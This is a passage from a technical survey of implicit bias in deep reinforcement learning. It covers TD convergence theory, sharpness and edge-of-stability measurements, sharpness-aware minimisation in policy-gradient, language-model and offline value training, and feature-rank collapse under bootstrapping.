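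Agazzi and Lu proved that if mean-field TD converges, its limit is the true value function. They assumed that the units together can approximate any function and that the units' initial weights are spread out widely enough. They did not prove that training converges. In 2020, Zhang and others proved that the error is low at some point during training, but not that it is low at the end.

Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, prove last-iterate convergence after adding a weight penalty and Gaussian noise. They analyse an objective with separate distributions for the target network, $p$, and the trained network, $q$:

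$$F(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V_p(s')-V_q(s))^2\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_q\|\theta\|^2 - \tau\,\mathcal H(q).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(q)$ measures how spread out the units are, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the noise. If the target distribution $p$ is fixed, this is a regression problem with a single minimiser, $T(p)$. In real TD, $p$ equals $q$, so the minimiser moves during training.

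The proof compares two rates. Noisy training approaches the current minimiser at a rate governed by $\rho\tau$, where the log-Sobolev constant $\rho$ measures how fast the noise lets the distribution settle. The constant $L_p$ bounds how strongly a change in the target distribution affects the objective. For this network,

$$L_p = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_\phi(s)\,L_\phi(s')\big],$$

where $L_\phi(s)$ is the steepest gradient that any unit can have at $s$. If $\rho\tau > L_p$, training approaches the minimiser faster than the minimiser moves away. The gap $G(t) = F(q_t,q_t)-F(q_t,T(q_t))$ then obeys

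$$G(t)\le e^{-2(\rho\tau-L_p)t}\,G(0).$$

The same condition ensures that $T$ shrinks the distance between any two distributions by a factor of at least $\rho\tau/L_p$. $T$ therefore has exactly one fixed point $q_\star$, and training converges to it exponentially. Stability here comes from the explicit penalty and noise, rather than from nearly constant gradients as in the lazy regime.

That stability biases the values. If some distribution $q^\pi$ represents the true value function exactly, the error of the limit, averaged over the stationary distribution, satisfies

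$$\|V_{q_\star}-V^\pi\| \le \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^\pi\,\|\,g)} ,$$

where $g$ is a Gaussian with variance $\tau/\lambda$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q^\pi$ is from it. Reducing the noise does not remove this bound, because $g$ also becomes narrower. As $\tau$ goes to zero with $\lambda$ fixed, $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ approaches $\frac{\lambda}{2}\mathbb{E}\|\theta\|^2$, the cost of the weights needed to represent the true values.

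The bias can be severe. Settai and colleagues give a checkable way to satisfy their condition. This method requires a weight penalty strong enough to outweigh all the curvature from the squared error. The distribution of unit weights then has a single peak. For units of the form $\tanh(c)\tanh(w^\top s+b)$, which their theory allows, the peak is at zero weights, where the units output zero. With little noise, the learned values are therefore close to zero whatever the rewards. Weaker penalties may also satisfy the general condition, but the theory does not yet provide a practical way to find them.

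Settai and colleagues ran experiments with finite networks and fixed policies in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. On Asterix, the TD loss eventually rose without regularisation, and regularisation suppressed the rise. On Breakout, training was stable even without regularisation. Noise had only a modest effect beyond that of the weight penalty. They did not estimate $\rho$ or $L_p$, so the experiments do not test the condition.

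The convergence theorem extends to soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version, as long as the data come from a fixed distribution. The accuracy bound also requires every state-action pair to appear in that distribution, and it contains the factor $1/\big((1-\gamma)\sqrt{d_{\min}}\big)$, where $d_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest pair. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d_{\min} = 1/10{,}000$, the factor is 10,000. If an action is missing from the data, training still converges to a unique solution, but the bound no longer limits its error. An explicit regulariser selects the solution in that case, so the theorem does not describe an implicit bias.

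### Feature learning in finite networks

*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* needs neither infinite width nor added regularisation, but it relies on a specially constructed environment. Each observation $x$ is a point on a $d$-dimensional sphere. The rewards and transitions depend on hidden quadratic functions of $x$, chosen so that the average TD target for action $a$ always has the form $c_a + x^\top C_a x$. This holds even when the next value comes from an inaccurate ReLU network, so the network being trained has a well-defined quadratic signal to learn.

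The main comparison starts two copies of a network from the same weights and trains them on the same data and targets, updating all the weights in one copy and only the output layer in the other. With unlimited data and width, a single full update moves the prediction $2(d+1)$ times as far towards the quadratic signal as an output-layer update does, where $d$ is the dimension of the observations. For $d = 10$, this is 22 times as far. With finite but sufficiently large data and width, the full update also gives a strictly lower prediction error. This result is a TD counterpart to earlier work by Damian and others on feature learning from a single gradient step in polynomial regression.

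A second construction shows how inaccurate values can teach earlier stages of an episode. There are two actions, $+1$ and $-1$, and only the final stage gives a reward. Under random actions, every state before the final stage has the same value for both actions, so evaluating the random policy would teach the earlier stages nothing. Q-learning uses the better action instead. Suppose the network has learned values of $c \pm \beta g(x')$ for the two actions at the next stage, where $g$ is a quadratic function. Their maximum is

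$$c+\beta\,|g(x')| .$$

In this environment $|g|$ correlates positively with $g$, and the current action affects the average of $g$ at the next stage. The target therefore shows which action is better as long as $\beta$ is positive, even if it is far too small. This signal moves back one stage per update, while later stages continue to improve.

For episodes of $H$ stages, the optimisation part of the error decays with the number of updates $K$ as $\exp[-\Omega(K/(Hd))]$. Further terms account for limited data and width, and these grow with $K$, so more training does not always improve the guarantee. The result allows the network to be wrong by a constant that is the same for both actions.

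Several features of the construction make learning easier than in ordinary deep Q-learning. Each stage has its own network, so an update cannot raise its own target, which prevents the feedback that causes divergence in shared networks. The agent acts uniformly at random during training and greedily only afterward, and every update uses newly collected episodes. The width sufficient for the final performance guarantee also grows roughly like $d^6$.

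The signal also becomes extremely weak in early stages. In the smallest case the theorem allows, the difference between the actions shrinks by a factor of at least 96 with each step back from the end. The error bound is the same absolute number for all stages, so it can hold even if the learned values in the earliest stages do not distinguish the actions. The total reward lost would be small, but the theorem does not show that useful features spread over long horizons.

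### Which supervised theorems carry over

The theories differ in what they cover. In the table, "changing data" means data from a policy that changes during training.

| Theory | Q-learning | Changing data | Finite width | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, lazy | Under a strong extra assumption | No | Yes, with an error term | No, averaged weights |
| Agazzi and Lu, lazy | No | No | Yes, with large enough $\alpha$ | Yes |
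| Agazzi and Lu, mean-field | No | No | No | No, only identifies possible limits |
| Berthier and colleagues, kernel | No | No | No | Only for idealised continuous training |
| St-Arnaud and colleagues, kernel | Yes, with frozen targets | Yes, for a given sequence | No | Gives the function at a finite time |
| Bordelon and colleagues, fixed features | No | No | No, many-feature limit | Yes, up to a plateau |
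| Settai and colleagues, mean-field | Soft Q-learning | No | No | Yes |
| *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* | Yes, in the constructed environment | No | Yes | Yes, up to error terms |

For Q-learning, Cai and colleagues also assume that the typical difference between any two functions in the linearised class on the recorded actions exceeds $\gamma$ times the typical difference between their maxima over actions. This fails when two functions have the same values on the data but different values for an action outside it, which is the situation that makes selection important in offline learning. Cai and colleagues call the assumption strong but knew of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning.

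Of the supervised results on implicit bias, the minimum-norm theorem has the clearest TD counterpart. The TD version is weaker because TD minimises the norm only given its own fitted values. It holds exactly for linear models and approximately for lazy networks. Spectral bias also carries over to TD, with learning speeds that depend on the transitions. Both results describe networks whose features hardly change during training.

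The global label-noise theorem of Damian and colleagues has no counterpart for value networks. The DR3 analysis covers only the neighbourhood of a solution, and the noise that Settai and colleagues add has the same strength in every direction, whereas label noise acts along the gradients of the predictions. None of these theories shows that training on a bootstrapped target produces the greedy, rank-by-rank learning seen in matrix factorisation. The maximum-margin theorem does not apply to squared TD errors. The theories also assume small steps, continuous training or fixed features, so they leave open whether large steps push value networks towards flatter regions.

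## Measurements of curvature and flat minima

In supervised learning, the step size limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. A few studies have measured sharpness in reinforcement learning, and others have modified training to seek flat regions. They don't all mean the same thing by "flat", which can describe either the training loss of an agent's value network or the expected return as a function of its policy's weights.

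### Flat loss and flat return

The TD loss only defines a surface if its target is frozen. With $\bar w$ for the weights of the target network, the loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\bar w}(s',a') - Q_w(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

While $\bar w$ stays fixed, the usual stability threshold of $2/\eta$ applies. Where every TD error is zero, the Hessian is $\mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$, where $g$ is the gradient of $Q_w(s,a)$. This Hessian does not include the gradient at the next state-action pair, which helps determine whether bootstrapping is stable. The earlier diverging transition, with features $(0.5,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and $\gamma=0.8$, has a frozen-target sharpness of 0.25, so regression on a fixed target converges at any step size below 8. TD still diverges at every step size.

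The other surface is the expected return, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t]$. At a flat maximum of the return, small changes to the policy's weights $\theta$ reduce it only slightly. If an agent acts greedily on its Q-values, only the ranking of the actions matters, so its return stays constant until a change in the weights alters the ranking in some state, and then jumps. With finitely many states and actions, the Hessian of the return is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a useful measure of flatness has to perturb the weights by a finite amount. The return of a stochastic policy varies more smoothly with the weights. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which entropy regularisation, a bonus for acting randomly, smoothed the loss landscape and reduced the number of local optima.

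The loss and return surfaces can differ even in a tiny problem, so that a small increase in the loss lowers the return while a much larger one leaves it unchanged. Suppose a state has two actions that end the episode with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and a table stores these values exactly. Raising both values by 10 adds 100 to the mean squared error but leaves the greedy policy unchanged. Lowering the better action's value by 0.06 and raising the other's by 0.06 adds only 0.0036, but the greedy policy now picks the worse action and the return falls from 1 to 0.9.

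For the same reason, a low TD loss need not mean a good policy. The loss also averages over the dataset, while the return depends on the states the agent reaches and on actions the dataset may not contain. Even zero loss does not guarantee a good policy, as the spurious solution found by Yin and colleagues illustrates.

### Sharpness during deep Q-learning

In *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023) tracked the sharpness of the frozen-target loss for DQN and C51 agents on the MinAtar versions of Breakout and Space Invaders. DQN predicts expected returns and uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. C51 predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns between −10 and 10, and uses a cross-entropy loss. Both networks had one convolutional layer and one hidden layer of 128 units.

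At their step size of 0.01, the stability threshold $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ is 200 without momentum and 360 with their momentum setting of $\beta=0.8$. It would be 380 at the common setting of 0.9. They computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue every 100 updates, mostly while training on mini-batches of 512 transitions, and compared four sources of data:

- one million transitions from a pre-trained agent that always acted greedily
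- one million transitions from the same agent with 30% of its actions chosen at random
- the last million transitions that the pre-trained agent had collected while it was learning
- the new agent's own experience, collected online.

The table shows where sharpness went relative to the threshold. "Offline" covers the three fixed datasets.

| Agent and game | Momentum | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
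| DQN, Breakout | With or without | Rises to the threshold and hovers there | Levels off below it |
| DQN, Space Invaders | With | Rises to the threshold and hovers there | Rises above it |
| DQN, Space Invaders | Without | Rises to the threshold and hovers there | Hovers briefly, then rises above it |
| C51, Breakout | With | Usually stays below | Starts far above, then falls below |
| C51, Breakout | Without | Slightly overshoots, then hovers | Rises orders of magnitude above |

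Offline DQN behaved much like supervised regression. Once sharpness reached the threshold, the loss became less stable. Refreshing the target network shifted the sharpness briefly but did not change its long-term trend. Bootstrapping with a target network and using data collected by a changing policy therefore do not prevent the edge of stability. Full-batch runs on 10,000 transitions from Breakout initially showed the same pattern, but the sharpness became unstable later in training.

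The online results are harder to interpret, because DQN departed from the pattern in opposite directions on the two games. This may be because the threshold applies to a fixed loss, whereas an online agent's loss changes with its replay buffer. The Huber loss could also contribute. Errors larger than 1 add nothing to the $gg^\top$ part of the Hessian, so a change in the share of large errors can by itself change the sharpness. Iordan and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

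C51 shows no consistent edge of stability. Its sharpness falls late in training, as it also tends to in supervised learning with a cross-entropy loss. Its very high sharpness in online training is less familiar from supervised learning. This high sharpness coincided with training difficulties, and adding momentum led to very poor results.

Sharpness did not track return in the offline DQN runs on Breakout. The agent trained on greedy data performed poorly, even though its sharpness hovered at the threshold, as theory predicts. Adding random actions to the data greatly improved its return but did not change how its sharpness behaved. The agent probably did poorly on greedy data because such data rarely contain the mistakes that a new agent makes. Iordan and colleagues did not try to relate curvature to return and leave this to future work, along with tests on larger environments and adaptive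 optimisers such as Adam.

These measurements provide limited support for an implicit bias towards flat minima. In the offline DQN runs, sharpness rose until the step size prevented any further increase. The step size therefore kept training from reaching the sharpest solutions, but training showed no tendency towards the flattest of the rest.

### Adam and larger networks

The missing Adam measurements matter because most deep reinforcement learning uses Adam or a similar optimiser. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient, so its stability depends on a rescaled Hessian. *Taming Curvature* (2026) gives the condition for a momentum setting of 0.9 as

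$$\lambda_{\max}\big(P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}\big) \approx \frac{38}{\eta}, \qquad P=\mathrm{diag}(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, $v$ is the running average of squared gradients and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The limit is ten times $3.8/\eta$ because Adam's momentum multiplies each new gradient by 0.1. At a step size of 0.00025, which Iordan and colleagues used to train the agent that generated their data, it is 152,000. Ordinary sharpness can't be compared with this number. A weight with a curvature of 50 and a typical gradient of 0.001, for example, has a rescaled curvature of 50,000.

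Bootstrapping complicates the measurement further. If the TD errors shrink tenfold, the gradients shrink with them, and the rescaled sharpness grows about tenfold even if $H$ stays the same. Updating the target network can raise the errors again and so lower the rescaled sharpness. A study of Adam would therefore need to record the sharpness with and without rescaling, and when the target network last changed.

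The theoretical limit is also only approximate. *The Road Taken* (2026) measured the edge for several families of optimisers and found systematic deviations from the classical threshold. Even plain gradient descent settled above it. For AdaGrad, another adaptive method, the ratio of the measured edge to the predicted one rose from 1.42 at a step size of 0.01 to 21.07 at 0.1. A value network may therefore exceed its predicted threshold for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning. No published study appears to have measured the rescaled sharpness of a value network during training with Adam, even on small games.

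### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Other studies deliberately seek flat regions and check whether the agent improves. Most use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which replaces the loss at the current weights with the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Finding the exact maximum would be too expensive, so each update uses an approximation:

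1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights.
2. Move the weights uphill by $\epsilon=\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again at this perturbed point.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the second gradient there.

The earlier hidden unit, $v\max(0,wx)$ trained on $x=1$, $y=1$, shows the effect. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $w^2-v^2$ constant, so unequal weights generally stay unequal. With SAM and small steps, this difference changes at the rate

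$$\frac{d}{dt}(w^2-v^2) = -\frac{2\rho\,|e|}{\sqrt{v^2+w^2}}\,(w^2-v^2),$$

where $e$ is the prediction error at the perturbed weights. The perturbation keeps $e$ away from zero even when the unperturbed error is tiny, so the weights drift towards $v=w=1$, the flattest solution. As with label noise, the extra flatness does not change the predictions.

A performance gain from SAM is therefore not evidence that flatness caused it, especially since Mason-Williams and colleagues often found that SAM ended in sharper minima. A convincing test has to measure both flatness and performance, and preferably rule out other effects of SAM's modified updates.

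### Flat return and robust control policies

*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) applies SAM to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In an illustrative navigation task with a narrow gap between two obstacles, PPO tends to take the shortest path, close to the obstacles, where a small error causes a collision. The SAM version keeps a safer distance. Its return is less sensitive to errors in its actions and to changes in its weights.

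Their theorem tries to make this connection exact. A maximum is $\mathcal E$-flat if every weight change of norm up to $\mathcal E$ leaves the return unchanged. A policy is $\Delta$-action robust if the return is also unchanged when an adversary shifts each action by up to $\Delta$. For a Gaussian policy with mean action $\mu_\theta(s)$ and fixed covariance, changing the weights by $\epsilon$ shifts the mean action by about $J\epsilon$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\mu_\theta$ with respect to the weights. From this they conclude that an $\mathcal E$-flat maximum is $\Delta^*$-action robust, with

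$$\Delta^* \le \|J\|\,\mathcal E + O(\mathcal E^2).$$

This is an upper bound, so it does not guarantee robustness. The proof shows that each small weight change produces some action shift, but a guarantee would require that every possible action shift come from some small weight change. Suppose there are two action coordinates, $J$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, and $\mathcal E=0.1$. The bound is about 1, but flatness only covers shifts of up to 0.01 in the second coordinate. A single weight change also shifts the actions at all time steps together, whereas an adversary can choose a separate shift at each step. A policy can also have a very flat return just because its weights barely affect its actions.

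*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result to allow the return to fall by up to a small tolerance. It also assumes that $J$ has full row rank, so weight changes can shift the action in every direction. This fills part of the gap, but the bound still uses the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a weight change, and a guarantee would depend on the smallest.

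The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Lee and Yoon trained five policies per method on three simulated robots and evaluated each policy 100 times. PPO and the SAM version used the same settings apart from SAM's radius. Lee and Yoon trained both in the normal environment and introduced disturbances only during testing. The table shows the largest Hessian eigenvalue, along with the average return before and after two of these disturbances. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2.

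| Robot | Method | Sharpness | Return with action noise | Return with 20% heavier torso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 15,193 | 4758 → 1469 | 4837 → 3865 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO with SAM | 276 | 6523 → 4949 | 6562 → 6210 |
| Hopper | PPO | 131 | 3217 → 1467 | 3215 → 1556 |
| Hopper | PPO with SAM | 81 | 3766 → 2312 | 3499 → 3508 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 7,240 | 4883 → 607 | 4957 → 782 |
| Walker2d | PPO with SAM | 272 | 5129 → 2033 | 5205 → 5284 |

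SAM lowered sharpness and improved robustness on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO ended at a solution 55 times as sharp as the one SAM found, and with a lower return. These results are evidence against a strong implicit bias towards flat solutions in PPO.

It is less clear that flatness explains the size of the gains. On Hopper, a heavier torso halved PPO's return, and SAM eliminated this drop while reducing sharpness by only 38%. PPO's sharpness was highest on HalfCheetah, yet reducing the ground friction there by 12% did not lower its return. SAM also raised the return in the undisturbed environment, so it may have helped optimisation more generally. The eigenvalues are for the raw Hessian and do not account for the preconditioning in Adam, which was used to train the policies.

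Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, which trains the agent against an opponent that disturbs it, can also produce robust policies without explicitly searching for flatness. With the heavier torso, its Walker2d policy lost only 50 points from a return of 4393. However, the method took 2411 seconds to reach a return of 3000 on Hopper, compared with 590 for PPO with SAM and 547 for ordinary PPO.

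On Hopper, radii of 0.001 and 0.005 brought little benefit, 0.01 worked best, and 0.05 and 0.1 made training unstable. Lee and Yoon also report results for TRPO, a related policy-gradient method, but these are not a reliable replication. All 12 values for ordinary TRPO under changed mass and friction are identical to those for PPO, which suggests a reporting error. *SHAPO* (2026) extends sharpness-aware policy optimisation to safe exploration.

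### Sharpness-aware training of language models

Policy-gradient training of language models allows a comparison at larger scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each of the model's answers, for example against the known solution to a maths problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group average, in standard deviations. GRPO has no value network and no bootstrapped target, so results obtained with it concern flat policies, not flat value losses.

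GRPO often improves a model's first answer but reduces the variety of its answers. Researchers measure this with Pass@K, the share of problems where at least one of $K$ answers is correct. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) added SAM to GRPO and two variants, DAPO and CISPO, to preserve that variety. They trained two small models on 7,500 maths problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks and three runs.

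| Model | Method | Pass@1, without → with SAM | Pass@256, without → with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 15.6 → 15.2 | 64.8 → 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO | 16.3 → 16.3 | 65.2 → 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | CISPO | 15.7 → 15.6 | 65.5 → 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 6.5 → 6.5 | 48.4 → 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DAPO | 6.7 → 6.4 | 47.9 → 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CISPO | 6.7 → 6.6 | 47.4 → 48.7 |

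Pass@256 rose in all six comparisons, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap each time. The difference was clearer on a coding test, where GRPO lowered Pass@256 from the original model's 91.5 to 85.6 while the SAM version lowered it only to 89.6, with intervals that do not overlap. However, Pass@1 was lower with SAM, at 54.5 instead of 56.7.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether SAM had reached a flatter region by adding small random perturbations to the Qwen model's weights and measuring the average increase in the GRPO loss on a fixed batch. The loss rose by 0.4434 after ordinary GRPO and by 0.0598 with SAM. As with PPO, ordinary training had not reached the flatter region by itself. Because the measurement used a fixed set of answers, it measures the flatness of GRPO's training loss and only indirectly that of the expected reward.

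Their explanation concerns the probabilities of different correct answers. To first order, SAM changes the update direction from $g$ to

$$g-\rho\,\frac{Mg}{\|g\|}, \qquad M=\frac1G\sum_i \hat A_i\, s_i s_i^\top ,$$

where $\hat A_i$ is the normalised score of answer $i$, $s_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability and $G$ is the number of answers. The correction can slow the growth of a likely correct answer's advantage over a rare one. But wrong answers have negative scores and contribute negatively to $M$, so this is not guaranteed. The theorem assumes that the correction outweighs the remaining terms over the whole run, and its conclusion then follows by simple rearrangement. The empirical support is better. During training, the SAM version kept more probability on rare correct answers than GRPO did.

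On SAM steps, the full method also removes the mean from the gradients and adjusts the radius to the difficulty of the problem. F-GRPO, which reduces the weight of easy problems without seeking flatness, reached a Pass@256 of 50.3 on the Llama model, almost the same as the 50.4 of GRPO with SAM. On the Qwen model it reached only 65.2, compared with 67.3 for GRPO with SAM. Flatness may therefore be one of several ways to preserve variety. Total training time was about 17 hours with or without SAM, because the method uses it only on every fifth or tenth step.

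*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation that takes less compute. Within a small radius $\rho$ of the parameters $\theta$, the highest loss is about $L(\theta)+\rho\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$, so the paper's method, GRPO-SG, aims to reduce the gradient norm. It gives more weight to tokens (the pieces of text that the model generates) if the model was confident in them, because unlikely tokens tend to produce large gradients.

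| Task | Model | GRPO | GRPO-SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6 | 43.0 |
| Logic puzzles, accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Questions answered with a search tool | Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8 | 27.3 |
| Questions answered with a search tool | Qwen3-4B | 35.2 | 40.2 |

These gains are large, but they provide little evidence about flat minima. Le and colleagues measured gradient norms, which fluctuated less than under GRPO, and did not measure the Hessian. The gradient is zero at every exact minimum, so its norm cannot distinguish sharp minima from flat ones. The results also depend heavily on how strongly the weights respond to confidence. On the logic puzzles, lowering the setting that controls this from 9 to 7 reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.46.

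The weights can also change which tokens the model learns from. The method multiplies the usual ratio of new to old token probability by a weight between 0.9 and 1.4, then clips the product at 1.24. At the first update on a batch, the ratio is 1, so the product equals the weight. By the published formula, the weight exceeds 1.24 for tokens with a logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) above about 17. These tokens then contribute no reward gradient if their answer scored above average. This stops the model from reinforcing tokens it already strongly favours, which could improve training regardless of sharpness.

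Flatness can also describe a learned reward model. In image generation, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluates the reward after small adversarial changes to the image, so that the generator gains less from exploiting narrow peaks in the reward model. Combining these image changes with perturbations of the weights reduced this exploitation the most.

### Sharpness-aware training of value networks

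Direct tests on value networks are rare. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) tested SAM with implicit Q-learning (IQL) and RIQL, a version of IQL designed for corrupted data. In IQL, the Q-function learns from the target $r+\gamma V(s')$, while $V$ learns from the Q-values of actions in the dataset, with more weight on underestimates so that $V$ tends towards the values of the better actions. This keeps actions outside the dataset out of the targets.

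The experiments used data for three simulated robots, with 30% of it corrupted either at random or with perturbations chosen to do the most damage. In the main experiments, SAM trained only $V$ and Adam trained the other networks. The scores are averages over three runs per setting.

| Corruption | IQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL | RIQL with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
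| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

With SAM, IQL improved in all 12 combinations of robot and corruption, but RIQL got worse in four of its 12. Some gains were large but varied across runs. When observations, actions and rewards were adversarially corrupted, IQL's score on Hopper rose from 16 to 55, with a standard deviation of 28. Xu and Chen used different SAM radii, from 0.1 to 1, for different robots and types of corruption.

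One paper proposes that corrupted data create sharp minima in the value loss and that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) avoids them. Its evidence of flatness, however, is a plot of one robot's return surface, which looks smoother with SAM. Because the paper does not report the sharpness of the value loss itself, the experiment cannot show whether SAM worked for the proposed reason.

On one corrupted HalfCheetah dataset, RIQL scored 26.0 without SAM. Averaged over four radii, applying SAM to $V$ raised the score to 29.0, while applying it to the Q-function or the policy lowered the score to 23.0 and 22.9, respectively. The differences are small relative to the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was 3.6 for the baseline. Still, the Q-function, whose target contains the reward and the discounted value of the next state, did worse with SAM on average. SAM helped when applied to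 $V$, which is trained by regression onto Q-values at the same state. This regression is closer to supervised learning than to a standard TD update.

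## Measurements of feature rank and generalisation between states

In supervised learning, gradient descent often leads to low-rank solutions, which can help a model ignore irrelevant variation in its inputs. A value network with the same bias might generalise better, or it might lose features it needs for later targets. Researchers have investigated this by counting the independent features a network uses and measuring how much an update at one state changes predictions at others.

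### Effective rank

Let the rows of a matrix $\Phi$ be the features of many state-action pairs. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly the features vary along each of a set of orthogonal directions. A year before the DR3 work, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this definition of effective rank:

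$$\mathrm{srank}_\delta(\Phi)=\min\Big\{k:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}\ \ge\ 1-\delta\Big\},\qquad \delta = 0.01 .$$

For example, the singular values 10, 5, 1, 0.1 and 0.05 add up to 16.15. The first two make up 92.9% of the sum and the first three make up 99.07%, so the effective rank is 3, while the ordinary rank is 5.

Effective rank can fall without any feature disappearing. If the first singular value grew from 10 to 110 and the others stayed the same, the effective rank would drop to 2. A linear readout could still represent exactly the same functions, but it would learn some of them very slowly. The kernel eigenvalues that set the speed of learning are the squared singular values, so the direction with value 0.05 takes 40,000 times as long to learn as the one with value 10.

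A network with low feature rank can still represent its current values. A Q-function with a single output needs only one feature, equal to Q itself, and a network with one output per action needs at most as many features as there are actions. Additional features matter when the network later has to fit different targets.

### Rank during Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues measured effective rank in DQN on Atari games, in soft actor-critic (SAC) on continuous-control tasks with simulated robots, and in fitted Q-iteration on a 16-by-16 grid world. In the offline experiments, rank fell in all three domains after an initial learning period. On Atari, where the features had 512 dimensions, it fell to about 20 to 100. Neither increasing the dataset from 2.5 million to 10 million transitions nor adding CQL's penalty on out-of-sample actions prevented the fall. The agents' scores generally fell along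 with the rank.

The online experiments varied the number of gradient updates per environment step. DQN normally makes one update every four steps. With more updates, its feature rank fell earlier and its scores were worse. Results on the robot tasks were less consistent. More updates lowered SAC's rank and return on Ant, but raised its rank on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, where performance remained good.

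The most direct evidence that the lost features mattered comes from the grid world, where Kumar and colleagues could compute the optimal Q-function exactly and check how well a linear readout of the learned features fitted it. The fitting error rose as the rank fell. In a variant whose inputs kept the states more distinct, the rank fell only slightly and the error decreased.

They then changed the training targets to find the cause:

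| Training targets | Effect on rank |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, with the network reinitialised before each round of fitting | Falls |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, which bootstraps from the values of a fixed policy | Falls |
| Monte-Carlo returns, the discounted rewards that actually followed | Rises, then stabilises |
| Exact values of the current policy, in the grid world | No significant fall |

These controls show that the fall in rank requires neither a changing policy nor poor starting weights, and they suggest that bootstrapping causes it. However, fitted Q-evaluation can also use out-of-sample actions in its targets, which Monte-Carlo returns never do. In the later DR3 experiments, bootstrapping from recorded next actions kept feature co-adaptation low, so out-of-sample actions may also explain part of the difference in rank.

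### Two theories of the fall

The first theory of Kumar and colleagues compares bootstrapping to self-distillation, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own predictions. It models the network as kernel regression with a regulariser of strength $c$, which stands in for stopping each round of fitting early. For a fixed policy with transition matrix $P$ and a fixed dataset, each round gives

$$Q_{k+1}=A\,(R+\gamma P Q_k),\qquad A=G(G+cI)^{-1},$$

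where $G$ is a kernel matrix. The matrix $A$ multiplies a component with kernel eigenvalue $g$ by $g/(g+c)$, so it shrinks components with small eigenvalues the most. Starting from zero, the values after $k$ rounds are

$$Q_k=A\,M_kR,\qquad M_k=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}S^i,\qquad S=\gamma PA .$$

If $S$ is normal, meaning it has orthogonal eigenvectors, the smaller singular values of $M_k$ shrink relative to the larger ones along an infinite sequence of rounds. If $S$ is also symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, the effective rank of $M_k$ never increases from one round to the next.

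Suppose every state leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1, with $\gamma=0.9$, so that all true values are 10. Let $A$ multiply one component by 0.9 and another by 0.5. Regression on the true values would give 9 and 5. Bootstrapping applies $A$ again in every round and converges to 4.74 and 0.91, which increases the ratio between the components from 1.8 to about 5.2. The weaker component does not vanish, because the reward restores some of it in each round.

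A fall in the effective rank of $M_k$ does not by itself mean that capacity has been lost, because it can also happen without regularisation. In that case, $A$ is the identity and $M_k$ approaches $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$, which maps every reward function to its exact values. The kernel model also has fixed features, so it cannot directly describe the learned features whose rank Kumar and colleagues measured.

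Their second theory lets the features change. It uses a deep linear network, $Q(x)=W_N\cdots W_1x$, with at least three layers, trained by gradient flow. If the layers below the output start balanced, their product follows nearly the same equation that Arora and colleagues derived for matrix factorisation, and its large singular values grow faster than its small ones.

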